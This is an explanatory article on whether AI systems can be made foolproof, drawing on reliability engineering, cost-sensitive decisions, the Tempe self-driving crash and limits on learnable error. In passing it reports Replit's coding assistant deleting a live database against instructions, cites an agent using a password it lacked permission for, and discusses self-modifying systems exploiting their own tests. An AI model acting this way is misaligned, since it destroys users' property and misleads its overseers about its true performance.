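# Can AI systems be made foolproof? Optimisation, real-world uncertainty and the limits of reliability engineering

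## What do engineers mean by reliable, safe and foolproof?

Reliability engineering studies how often and why machines fail, and how to build them to fail less. Its mathematics began with nineteenth-century insurers, who had to price policies on ships and lives, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST. Engineers now apply it to memory chips, fuel pumps, aircraft and nuclear reactors.

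Companies have recently begun to put software that learns from examples, instead of following rules a programmer wrote, into machines that can hurt people. A driverless taxi uses such software to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. A language-model agent, a program that carries out tasks such as writing code or sending email, uses it for nearly every decision. Both work in an open world, where they encounter things nobody mapped or modelled in advance, and both make mistakes. Whether anyone can build one that never does harm depends partly on the technology and partly on what people ask of it. Engineers distinguish between "reliable", "safe" and "foolproof", which people use interchangeably in everyday speech, because a system can have one of these properties and lack the others.

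### Reliability and its arithmetic

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function under stated conditions for a stated period. The number means little without the conditions and the period. NIST gives the example of a car's fuel pump that runs 800 hours a year. About 30% of such pumps fail within five years, so the five-year reliability is about 70%, while the same formula gives about 97% for the first year alone. The required function must also be specified, because a failure is an event in which the system does not perform that function or performs it unacceptably. NIST leaves the engineer and the customer to agree beforehand which events count as failures.

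The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as an hour, a mile or a task. For most products it changes with age in a pattern that engineers call the bathtub curve. It starts high, while manufacturing defects come to light, then stays level for most of the product's life, and climbs again as materials wear out. On the level stretch the failure rate is a constant, λ, and the reliability over a time t is

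R(t) = exp(−λt)

The average time to failure is then 1/λ. For repairable machines, this is called the mean time between failures. It is easy to misread because most units fail before reaching it. NIST's *Exponential*, another page of the handbook, uses a failure rate of 0.01 per hour, which gives an average life of 100 hours. A unit's chance of lasting that long is exp(−1), or about 37%. A machine needs a mean time between failures of about a million hours to have a 99.9% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing.

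The strength of the classical method is that engineers can calculate a machine's reliability from the reliability of its parts. If the machine works only when every part works, the parts are in series, and engineers multiply their reliabilities. A machine with a hundred such parts, each 99.9% reliable, works with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. With a thousand parts, the probability falls to about 37%.

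Redundancy increases reliability. If either of two parts can do the job alone, they are in parallel, and the engineer multiplies their probabilities of failure. Two brakes that each fail once in 1,000 demands will both fail once in a million demands. NIST gives the related example of a space probe whose computer lasts 30 months on average. One computer has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission. Adding a second, which stays off until the first fails, raises that chance to 81%.

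All of this holds only if the parts fail independently. Suppose that one in ten of those brake failures comes from a cause that disables both brakes at once, such as a leak in a shared hydraulic line. The pair then fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times the rate calculated by multiplication. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it does occur in practice. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, therefore treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

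### Safety

Reliability concerns whether a system does its job, while safety concerns harm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of US engineers and computer scientists, defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. On this definition, safety is a matter of degree, and no system has zero risk. The tolerable level also varies with the setting. The committee notes, for example, that the Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would accept today.

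A system can be safe but unreliable, like a car that injures nobody because it never leaves the garage. A system can also be reliable but unsafe, as in an example that the textbook chapter *Safety* takes from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of pressurised flammable gas more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve that lets gas out when the pressure climbs too high can make the tank safer, even with thinner walls. The same chapter points out that accidents also happen when every component works as specified, because the components interact in a way that nobody foresaw or because someone uses the system outside the conditions it was built for.

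The valve is an example of fail-safe design, in which the engineer assumes that something will break and designs the system so that the failure does little damage. Elisha Otis demonstrated this in New York in 1853 by riding a lift above a crowd and having an assistant cut the cable. The brake caught and stopped the lift in mid-air.

In *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a set of lectures on industrial protection equipment, Rausand requires a safety device to act whenever a dangerous deviation occurs and to stay idle when none has occurred. A device that shuts down a chemical plant for no reason has therefore failed, even if it also responds to every real danger. Rausand adds that some machines are safe only while something keeps controlling them, which matters a good deal for vehicles. A lift can stop safely, but an aircraft at cruising height can't. Whether a car can do so depends on where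 it is, since standing still is safe at the kerb and dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway.

### Foolproof design

A foolproof system cannot fail harmfully under any use or condition it may meet. This is a much stronger property than a low failure rate. Engineers come close to it for some simple objects.

The best-known foolproofing practice comes from Japanese car factories. Around 1963, Arakawa Auto Body installed a device that prevented workers from welding seat parts on backwards. When the head of department explained it to the staff as *bakayoke*, or foolproofing, a part-time employee burst into tears and asked whether she had really been such a fool. Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who helped to shape Toyota's production system, heard the story and changed the name to *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing, after the word for a slip that anyone can make. Lean Blog's *Poka-Yoke and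 Shigeo Shingo* (2024) reprints his account. The new name reflected the view, which Hamilton (2020) attributes to Shingo in *Mistake-Proofing Mistakes*, that mistakes are inevitable but the defects they cause can be avoided.

Some of these devices make the mistake physically impossible. The British three-pin plug, an example in the University of Leeds' *Preventing inadvertent errors*, fits into the socket only one way. Others make the mistake obvious while it is still easy to fix. Grout and Downs' *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC* describes a worker who assembles a switch with two buttons and sometimes forgets to put a spring under one of them. To prevent this, the worker counts two springs into a small dish before starting. If a spring is still in the dish at the end, the worker knows that one is missing from the switch.

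Such simple devices work well because their designers can list every possible error and prevent each one. For example, a user can try to insert a 3.5-inch computer diskette in eight ways, with any of four edges first and either face up. The four sideways attempts do not fit because the diskette is not square. A cut-off corner lets the drive block three of the other four, leaving only the correct one.

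*What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, a guide for hospitals, states that the designer must know the correct action well before anyone performs it. Mistake-proofing therefore does more against slips, where a person means to do the right thing and fumbles, than against errors of judgement, where the person chooses the wrong action. The three-pin plug prevents wrong insertion, but it doesn't stop anyone from plugging in a faulty heater. An engineer who wanted to mistake-proof a city street would need a list of everything that can happen there and the right response to each event.

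### One failure in a billion hours

When engineers cannot rule out a failure, they limit how often it may happen, with stricter limits for worse consequences. The FAA's guidance groups the possible failure conditions of a large aircraft into classes by severity and limits how often failures in each class may occur.

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
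|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years. The figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and the aircraft as a whole has a looser target. The International Federation of Airworthiness reconstructs the reasoning by taking a goal of less than one accident per ten million flight hours for all the aircraft's systems together and dividing it by about 100, the assumed number of failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

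No single part has to be that reliable. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single element may fail during a flight, however unlikely, and to make sure the failure would not be catastrophic. Designers can reach very low failure rates by combining parts. Three independent channels that each fail once in 1,000 hours will all fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. Meeting the target therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the channels fail independently, and the FAA treats the calculation as a supplement to engineering judgement, never a replacement.

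Factories, railways and chemical plants use a similar scale. The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 allows between one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and one per million hours. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between one per 100 million hours and one per billion hours. The National Academies committee suggests, for example, level 1 for traffic lights and level 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls.

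George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired that committee. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports his view that machine-learning researchers "may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent", while builders of safety-critical systems want an error rate of one in a billion. Taken at face value, the machine-learning error rate is 30 to 50 million times higher.

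That factor compares figures with different units. An accuracy of 97% usually means that a model gave the right answer for 97 of 100 test items, such as photographs, while the aviation target counts catastrophic conditions per hour of flight. A car's cameras take many pictures every second, and one wrong label seldom causes a crash, since the next picture may correct it or another sensor may disagree. So the comparison does not measure how dangerous a car with a 97% accurate camera system would be. Even so, the two professions' ideas of a good result differ by more than a change of units can explain. The committee judges that statistical learning alone has essentially no chance of closing the gap, and that designers must therefore build systems that can cope with a component that is often unsure or wrong.

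### How a learned system is made

The gap comes from how engineers produce such a component. A programmer can write a rule that inflates an airbag when the car slows more sharply than a certain threshold, but no one can write a comparable rule that picks out pedestrians from the brightness values of a few million pixels. Engineers instead collect a large number of example images and have people label what each one shows. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, then produces an answer for each image. A second formula, the loss function, turns the errors into a score, with different penalties for missing a pedestrian, labelling a cyclist as a pedestrian or drawing a box in the wrong place. An algorithm shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average score, and repeats this until the score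 stops improving much. Language models are trained in much the same way, except that they first learn to predict the next word of a text, so the text itself supplies the right answers. The result is a very long list of numbers that works well on average, with no written rule for any particular case. Even a perfect score on the examples would not guarantee a correct answer on the next image.

The two professions also differ in where they expect a system to work. According to Pappas, safety engineers restrict the domain until they reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers want a model that works in every environment. Makers of driverless cars have adopted the engineers' approach by giving each vehicle an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to drive.

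A boundary of that kind helps, but the classical method needs three further things from whatever is inside it. The first is known parts, each with a measured failure rate. A model's billion parameters do not count as parts, because no single parameter does a job at which it could fail. The second is independent failures, or at least an honest estimate of how dependent they are. Two networks trained on similar images may well fail on the same unusual one. The third is a specification that states, precisely enough to check, what the system must do for every permitted input. Training examples only illustrate what the engineers want, and *Safety* notes that for some learned models it is hard even to say what a correct output would be.

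## What counts as a failure when a system only optimises?

Tax law determines one right answer for each taxpayer, so a program that calculates income tax has a bug if it gets any return wrong, even if 98% of returns are right. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, contrast such a program with one that writes captions for photographs. No document states the correct caption for each photograph, and two people may well disagree about it. Engineers who train a system to improve its average score on such a task expect some to be poor, and ask whether enough captions are good.

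Unlike the program in the tax example, most ordinary software has informal or incomplete specifications, but when someone complains, its programmers can usually work out what it should have done. With a learned system that may be impossible. Even where everyone agrees on the right answer, one wrong answer doesn't show that the system is defective, because nobody expected it to be right every time. Kästner and colleagues point out that engineers may be happy with 30% correct answers on a hard problem and unimpressed by 99% on another.

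An engineer could still decide to count every wrong answer as a failure. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works out what follows from that choice. Give each wrong answer a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0. The expected loss, which is the average cost of the system's errors over the situations it meets, then equals the probability of a wrong answer:

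expected loss = Σ P(x) × [1 if the answer to input x is wrong, 0 if it is right] = P(wrong answer)

Under this definition, lowering the expected loss is the same as making the system more reliable. A pump fails at an unpredictable moment because its parts wear, but an image classifier with fixed parameters gives the same answer to the same image every time. It is always wrong about certain images, so its probability of failure is the chance of receiving one of them. Its failure rate therefore depends on the images it receives as well as on the model, and can rise even if the model stays the same.

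Counting every wrong answer also treats all errors alike, including harmless ones. Kästner and colleagues describe an experiment by Nushi and colleagues on a captioning system built from three models. One lists the objects in a photograph, another writes candidate captions from the list, and a third picks the best caption. The system described one photograph as a teddy bear on top of a computer, although it contained no computer. When the researchers corrected the list of objects by hand, the caption got worse because it now included an invented person holding the bear, even though a count of the first model's errors would have shown an improvement.

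### When should the car brake?

Engineers handle unequal errors by giving each kind a cost. The standard rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out, is to choose whichever option has the lowest expected cost. Suppose that missing a pedestrian costs 10,000 times as much as a needless stop, and let p be the probability that a pedestrian is ahead. Driving on has an expected cost of 10,000p. Stopping has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the stop is needless only if the road is clear. The car should stop when

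10,000p > 1 − p, or p > 1/10,001

which is about 1 in 10,000. In general, according to *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined costs of a false alarm and a miss.

Now suppose the probability is 1 in 20,000. Driving on has an expected cost of 0.5 and stopping a cost of almost 1, so the car drives on. If a fleet of such cars meets a million moments like this one, a pedestrian will be there in about 50 of them. Those 50 misses cost 500,000 units, while stopping every time would have cost nearly a million. No other rule does better with the same costs and information, but this one is still wrong 50 times. The car's sensors can't distinguish those 50 moments from the other 999,950, so the error is irreducible with those sensors. Designers could lower the threshold, but to rule out every miss they would have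 to make the car stop whenever the probability was above zero, and it would hardly move.

The example simplifies driving. A real car can correct itself a moment later, or slow down instead of stopping, so most of the 50 misses need not end in a collision. But the car also needs a decision rule for those later moments, and that rule will involve the same trade-off.

Whether the 50 misses are failures depends on the standard, because the car applied the rule correctly but misjudged the road. The rule also depends on two numbers that may be wrong, the probability and the cost ratio. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that the threshold is optimal only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that events it rates at 1 in 20,000 happen that often. If they happen once in 5,000 times instead, the fleet misses 200 people, at a cost of two million units, and should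 have stopped. That is a defect in a fairly ordinary sense, and engineers can look for it by comparing predictions with what happened. The cost ratio, however, can't be found by measuring the car. With a ratio of 30,000 instead of 10,000, the same car would have stopped for all 50 people.

### What the average leaves out

A mean score also does not show how bad the worst errors are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) complain that the usual measure of a language-model agent, its average task success rate, does not distinguish a formatting slip from the deletion of files. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

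Imagine two agents that each make 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 tasks, so that both are 99% accurate. Every mistake by the first costs $10 to put right. The second makes 999 mistakes of that kind and one that destroys a customer database, at a cost of $1 million. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give a simple measure that separates them:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

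A violation occurs when the system breaks a requirement, and the second term is the average severity of violations. If every mistake counts as a violation, the first agent's risk is 0.01 × $10, or 10 cents per task. The second agent's is 0.01 × $1,009.99, or about $10.10.

Splitting the formula further can help, because not every violation causes harm. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, multiplies the probability of a failure by the probability that the failure leads to harm despite the safeguards, and by the average severity of that harm. Suppose an agent tries to pay out an excessive refund of $500 in one request out of 100, and a separate check on the server blocks 99 out of 100 such attempts. The check reduces the expected loss from $5 to 5 cents per request, although the agent is no more accurate. Srivastava adds that this calculation covers only harm that begins with a failure. People can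 also be harmed when a system does what its makers intended, or when someone misuses it.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which Rabanser and colleagues cite as the source of the product formula, rejects that formula. Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. An analyst can use the list to draw a curve that gives the probability of suffering at least a given amount of damage. For the second agent, the curve would show a 1 in 100 chance per task of losing at least $10 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing at least $1 million. An owner who could not survive the larger loss needs to know about that risk, which the figure of $10.10 doesn't reveal.

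The mean is also hard to estimate when severity is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the total. Suppose the owner tests the second agent on 10,000 tasks. There is about a 90% chance that the test includes no database disaster, and the measured risk is then about 10 cents per task. If the test includes one disaster, the measured risk is about $100 per task. Almost no test of that size would produce the true figure of $10.10.

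Pan and colleagues describe heavy-tailed severity as common among agents, though they offer no loss data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on how insurers might cover such systems, says only that losses could become heavy-tailed if companies do little to control the worst cases. Insurers normally sell many policies so that premiums from customers who don't claim help pay for those who do. This stops working if the tail is heavy enough, because one loss can exceed everything else in the insurer's book, and each new policy adds more exposure to catastrophe than premium to pay for it.

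Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, so that an agent's punctuality and consistency cannot offset a disaster. But their safety measure is still a mean. It scores a severe violation at 1 and a mild one at 0.25, so four mild violations count as much as one severe one.

### What a claim of reliability needs

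If neither accuracy nor average loss is enough, engineers have to state separately what a reliable system must avoid. Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers and statisticians, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

Their definition of failure covers how a system reaches a result as well as the result itself. An agent that completes a task by using a password it had no permission to use has failed. A language model that reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning has also failed, because the same reasoning may give a wrong answer next time. Noticing a gap in its information and asking a person for help counts as success for an agent. This rule needs a limit, because otherwise an agent could avoid ever failing by asking for help with everything, which would make it useless.

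The operating envelope states who will use the system, what inputs and tools it will have, and what attacks it must withstand. For a driverless car, it includes the operational design domain. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) compares this to how medicine treats drugs. A clinical trial shows only that a certain dose, on a certain schedule, helps patients of a certain kind, so a doctor who prescribes outside those limits cannot rely on the trial. The comparison suits neural networks, whose workings are poorly understood, because doctors can also use a drug safely without fully understanding how it acts in the body.

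The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it becomes outdated when conditions change. If the company changes the model, the data it draws on or the tools it can use, Pan and colleagues propose that engineers document the change and retest whatever it affects. Evidence can also become outdated when the system stays the same. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of a model that learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. As the virus mutates and those symptoms become less typical, doctors can learn less and less from the model's original test results.

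This rule is sound but hard to apply, because developers revise AI systems often and rare failures take a long time to observe. Srivastava proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the configuration it came from, an expiry date and the components it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed components. Nobody has yet shown that the scheme improves decisions. It should work best for changes with a clear boundary, such as a new payment tool. Retraining the model is harder to handle, because nearly every test result depends on the model.

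Within these limits, Pan and colleagues keep most of the classical methods and reinterpret their terms.

| Classical method | On a conventional machine | On an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis: listing how each part can fail and what would follow | Leaks, cracks, short circuits | Also bad handoffs between components, corrupted memory, unauthorised actions |
| Accelerated testing: adding stress so that failures appear sooner | Heat, vibration, continuous running | Reworded or hostile inputs, unbalanced training data, broken tools |
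| Recurrent-event models: estimating how often failures recur per unit of exposure | Hours or cycles of use | Miles, hours spent on tasks, or calls to tools |
| Reliability growth: checking whether repairs lower the failure rate | A redesigned or replaced part | Retraining, a revised policy, tighter permissions |

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Public collections of AI incidents show what can go wrong, but they can't show how often, because nobody records the tasks that went well. Even when companies report their mileage, as those testing self-driving cars in California must, ranking them by number of failures can give a different order from ranking them by failures per mile.

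Stress testing is harder to apply to AI systems. Heat speeds up known chemical and mechanical processes, so an engineer can often convert hours in a hot oven into years of normal use. No comparable formula converts a thousand hostile prompts into months of ordinary conversation. Such prompts can reveal ways a system might fail, but Pan and colleagues say researchers need observations from real use to estimate failure rates.

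Repair changes its meaning the most. Replacing a worn bearing leaves the rest of a machine as it was, but retraining a network can shift all its parameters, so fixing one error may introduce another elsewhere. Pan and colleagues therefore treat each update as a new version, to be tested independently and compared with the old one in use. They concede that the records needed for such comparisons mostly don't exist for agents, and that many recommended safeguards are good practice but nobody has measured their effect on failure rates.

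### When the score itself is wrong

A system can also meet its objective and fail because the objective was the wrong one. Engineers usually cannot measure what they want directly, so they train on a proxy, a quantity that tends to rise and fall with it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Optimisation favours any change that raises the score, even one that doesn't serve the goal. Ratti and Zuchowski describe medical image classifiers that use shortcuts, meaning non-medical information encoded in the images. Such a model can score well until it is given images that lack this information. More training on the same proxy doesn't remove the problem and may increase the model's reliance on the shortcut.

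People who tune a system by hand can make the same mistake, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's engineers had wanted the car to make fewer violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, they added a feature called action suppression, which held back any planned braking for one second and handed control to the human safety driver. It took effect when the car could still have braked to soften the impact, and the driver braked only after the car had hit Herzberg. The Los Angeles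 Times (2018) reported that Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving.

A low number of needless hard stops is a reasonable proxy for good driving. Engineers can reduce that number by making the car better at recognising what is in front of it, or by delaying every hard stop, including the necessary ones, as action suppression did.

Pan and colleagues expect the problem to become more serious if AI systems begin to modify themselves. A system that keeps any change that raises its test score may keep changes that exploit a weakness in the test. Its makers would then mistake the rising score for progress.

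### Is failure only a convention?

If people choose the objective, the cost ratio and the definition of failure, a sceptic may say that "failure" is only a label. A company could make its system perfectly reliable by redefining the word. *Miscomputation in software* (2017) is written as a conversation, in which one speaker argues similarly that if the tests are the specification, a program that passes them cannot fail. The speakers also discuss whether a bad translation that Google Translate had learned from Ukrainian web pages was an error if the software had followed its learning algorithm faithfully. One speaker answers that the real specification must have been to translate accurately, but admits that this sounds more like a marketing slogan than a specification.

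The Tempe crash shows what is wrong with the sceptic's conclusion. KQED quoted the investigators' early finding that "all aspects of the self-driving system were operating normally" at the time, with no fault messages. By the standards set for the software, nothing had failed, but a woman was dead. The National Academies committee defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, none of which depends on what Uber wrote in a specification. A definition of failure that leaves out a pedestrian's death is therefore a bad one, and people outside the company can say so.

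Harm only partly determines what counts as a failure, though. People still have to decide how much risk is tolerable, which the committee leaves to discussion among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. The harm in Tempe also doesn't show whether the failure lay in the recognition software, the suppression feature, or the reliance on a human to step in. For a captioning system that injures nobody, the definition of failure is mostly a matter of agreement.

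Where harm is possible, engineers can reason backwards from it to a requirement for a single component. Pai does this for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The pilots are also watching for signs, so a missing warning belongs to the "minor" class of failure conditions, which aviation rules allow about once in 1,000 flight hours. After dividing that allowance among the parts of the system, Pai arrives at a limit for sign detection of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. A neural network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. The system therefore misses the sign only if the network misses it in 7 or more images. If the network misses the sign in one image out of ten, and the misses are independent, the probability is

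P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12, or about 0.00005

That is 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. So a network that is wrong about one image in ten can meet a safety requirement, and a single missed image does not count as a failure of the system. As with the paired brakes, the result holds only if the misses are independent. If glare on the sign spoiled all 12 images whenever it spoiled one, the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the limit.

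## Can more training bring the error rate to zero?

A company whose system makes too many mistakes can train it for longer, train it on more examples, or build a larger network. Each usually helps, but how much it can help depends on where the mistakes come from. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet worked out a way to divide a learned system's error into parts. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same division in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* to review what mathematicians can prove about modern networks.

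Suppose that the best classifier anyone could build for some task is wrong 0.2% of the time. A network of the design the company has chosen would be wrong 0.5% of the time, even with ideal parameters. The parameters that best fit the training examples give 1.2%, because the examples are only a sample of what the system will meet. The training algorithm stops before it finds those parameters, and the finished network is wrong 1.5% of the time. The steps between these figures are the parts of its error:

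expected loss = irreducible error (0.2%) + approximation error (0.3%) + estimation error (0.7%) + optimisation error (0.3%)

Approximation error comes from a model's design. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a kind of language model common in the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man should end with "his mind". The model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it gets at least half of these endings wrong however much text it trains on. A model that takes in the whole sentence doesn't have this problem.

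Estimation error comes from having too few examples, and optimisation error from an incomplete search for the best parameters. Bottou and Bousquet set out how each part typically responds to a change in the training:

| Part of the error | More examples | Larger network | More thorough optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | No change | No change | No change |
| Approximation | No change | Falls | No change |
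| Estimation | Falls | Tends to rise | No change |
| Optimisation | Varies | Varies | Falls |

Reducing any one of these parts takes computing time away from the others. Bottou and Bousquet found that when computing time is limited, a crude algorithm that adjusts the parameters after each example can do better than a precise one, because it gets through more examples. Estimation error also does not necessarily rise with a network's size. Jiao and colleagues describe proofs that rely on limiting the magnitude of a network's parameters instead of their number, and these can give useful guarantees even when the network has more parameters than training examples.

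Estimation error can fall very slowly. In one standard problem that Jiao and colleagues analyse, the system learns a smooth function of d numbers from n noisy examples, and the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(−2β/(2β + d))

where β measures how smooth the function is. With β = 1 and two input numbers, four times as many examples halve the error. With 100 input numbers, halving it takes 2⁵¹ times as many, or about two million billion. A photograph contains far more than 100 numbers, yet networks learn from photographs, because real images have a structure that the general formula ignores. The formula does show how much depends on that structure.

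Measurements of language models fit a similar pattern. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, quotes the usual formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, for the loss of a model with N parameters and D words or word fragments of training text:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here α and β are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. As the model and its training text grow, the terms that contain N and D shrink towards zero but never reach it, while E stays the same. If β were 0.3, for example, cutting the D term to a tenth of its size would take about 2,000 times as much text.

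### A child in the fog

Irreducible error is error that no system could avoid because its inputs do not determine the right answer. Imagine 100,000 camera frames, each showing either a bag or a child. In 2,000 of them, fog makes the two look exactly alike, and one in ten of those frames shows a child.

A classifier receives the same pixels whether the object is a bag or a child, so it has no basis for answering differently. If it always answers "bag" for the foggy frames, it is wrong 200 times. If it always answers "child", it is wrong 1,800 times, and mixing the two answers at random gives a figure in between. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes on the 98,000 clear frames is therefore wrong at least 0.2% of the time. In general, with p(x) as the probability that input x shows a child,

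irreducible error = Σ P(x) × min[p(x), 1 − p(x)]

which here is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002. Statisticians call this the Bayes error.

The classifier with the fewest errors misses all 200 children. If a missed pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, as in the earlier braking example, the car should brake for every foggy frame. It would then make 1,800 needless stops but miss no children, so a car can avoid the worst errors even when some errors are unavoidable.

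The 0.2% figure is also specific to this camera and these conditions. A thermal camera that could tell a warm child from a cold bag would remove the error. Patrone and Kearsley (2025) make the general point in *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* that a perfect classifier exists whenever no input can come from two different classes. With the same camera, the minimum error would rise to 1% outside a school, where half of the foggy frames might show a child.

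Knowing the irreducible error of a real task would tell engineers when to stop training and buy a better sensor. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) describes using it to separate a model's faults from the difficulty of the task. Irreducible error is hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability that a given blurry image shows a child. One approach asks several people to label each image and treats their disagreement as the uncertainty, but people also disagree through carelessness, which inflates the estimate. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows a case in which an existing method's estimate of the lowest possible error was higher than the error of an actual image classifier. When a system stops improving, its makers often can't tell whether they have reached the limit of the task or only of their method.

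### The reliability ceiling

Majumdar extends the idea of irreducible error from simple labels to any output a model can generate, such as a paragraph or a program. The measure comes from information theory. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone sees the input, in bits. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which seeing the input X reduces that uncertainty. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty that the input removes:

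R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

In the fog example, suppose that one in ten clear frames shows a child, the same rate as in the foggy frames. Before seeing a frame, an observer has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether it shows a child. A clear frame removes all of this uncertainty and a foggy frame removes none, so the average reduction is 98% and R* is 0.98. The best classifier is right 99.8% of the time, so R*, which is a share of information, shouldn't be read as the probability of being right.

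No model can exceed the ceiling because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. A model computes an internal representation T from its input and then an answer Ŷ from T. The answer can depend on the truth only through the input. If the model also uses random numbers, they carry no information about what is in the fog. Each step of the computation can lose information about the truth but can't create any, so

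I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Dividing by H(Y) shows that the answer can resolve at most a share R* of the uncertainty. The argument doesn't depend on the model's size, design or training, so it applies to every model that receives the same input.

Majumdar splits the remaining gap into two parts:

1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

The resolvable gap, δᵣ, comes from information that exists but is missing from the input, so more context can close it. For example, a doctor can order another test, and a language model can search a database or ask the user what they meant. The fog example is also a resolvable gap, because another sensor could supply the missing information. The subjective gap, δᵤ, cannot be closed, because it comes from questions with no fixed answer, such as which ending suits a story best.

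The ceiling is 1 for tasks such as proofs, sums and programs with a complete specification, because the problem statement fully determines whether an answer is correct. Many different programs can meet the same specification, but Majumdar counts them as the same answer. These tasks have no irreducible error, but a model can still get a sum wrong because of its design, its examples or its training.

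As evidence, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the leading models have similar scores. The top scores are nearly perfect on the mathematics benchmarks but well below the maximum on most of the writing benchmarks. This fits the theory but doesn't establish it, since models with similar training could also get stuck at the same score because they share a weakness. A low ceiling also doesn't necessarily mean many bad results. A request for a story may do little to determine which one the model writes, but the reader may be happy with any of a thousand.

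### Proofs that some error must remain

Several theorems appear to rule out error-free learning even when the input determines the answer. They rest on different assumptions, and most concern whether errors exist rather than how often they occur.

The no-free-lunch theorems apply when nothing connects the examples a system has seen to those it hasn't. Take 1,000 possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner that has seen the labels of 500. Across every possible way to label the other 500, each unseen input is a 0 half of the time and a 1 the other half. Averaged over all these labellings, every learner therefore gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, or 25% of all the inputs. Real tasks are much easier because similar inputs usually have the same label. For example, a photograph of a child still shows a child after one pixel changes. The theorems show that a learner needs some assumption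 about how new cases resemble old ones, and that it will do badly where the assumption is false.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every language model will hallucinate, however much data it receives. Hallucination usually means a plausible but false statement, but in this proof a model hallucinates if it gets even one question wrong. The proof assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, and it defines a model as any program that always finishes and gives an answer.

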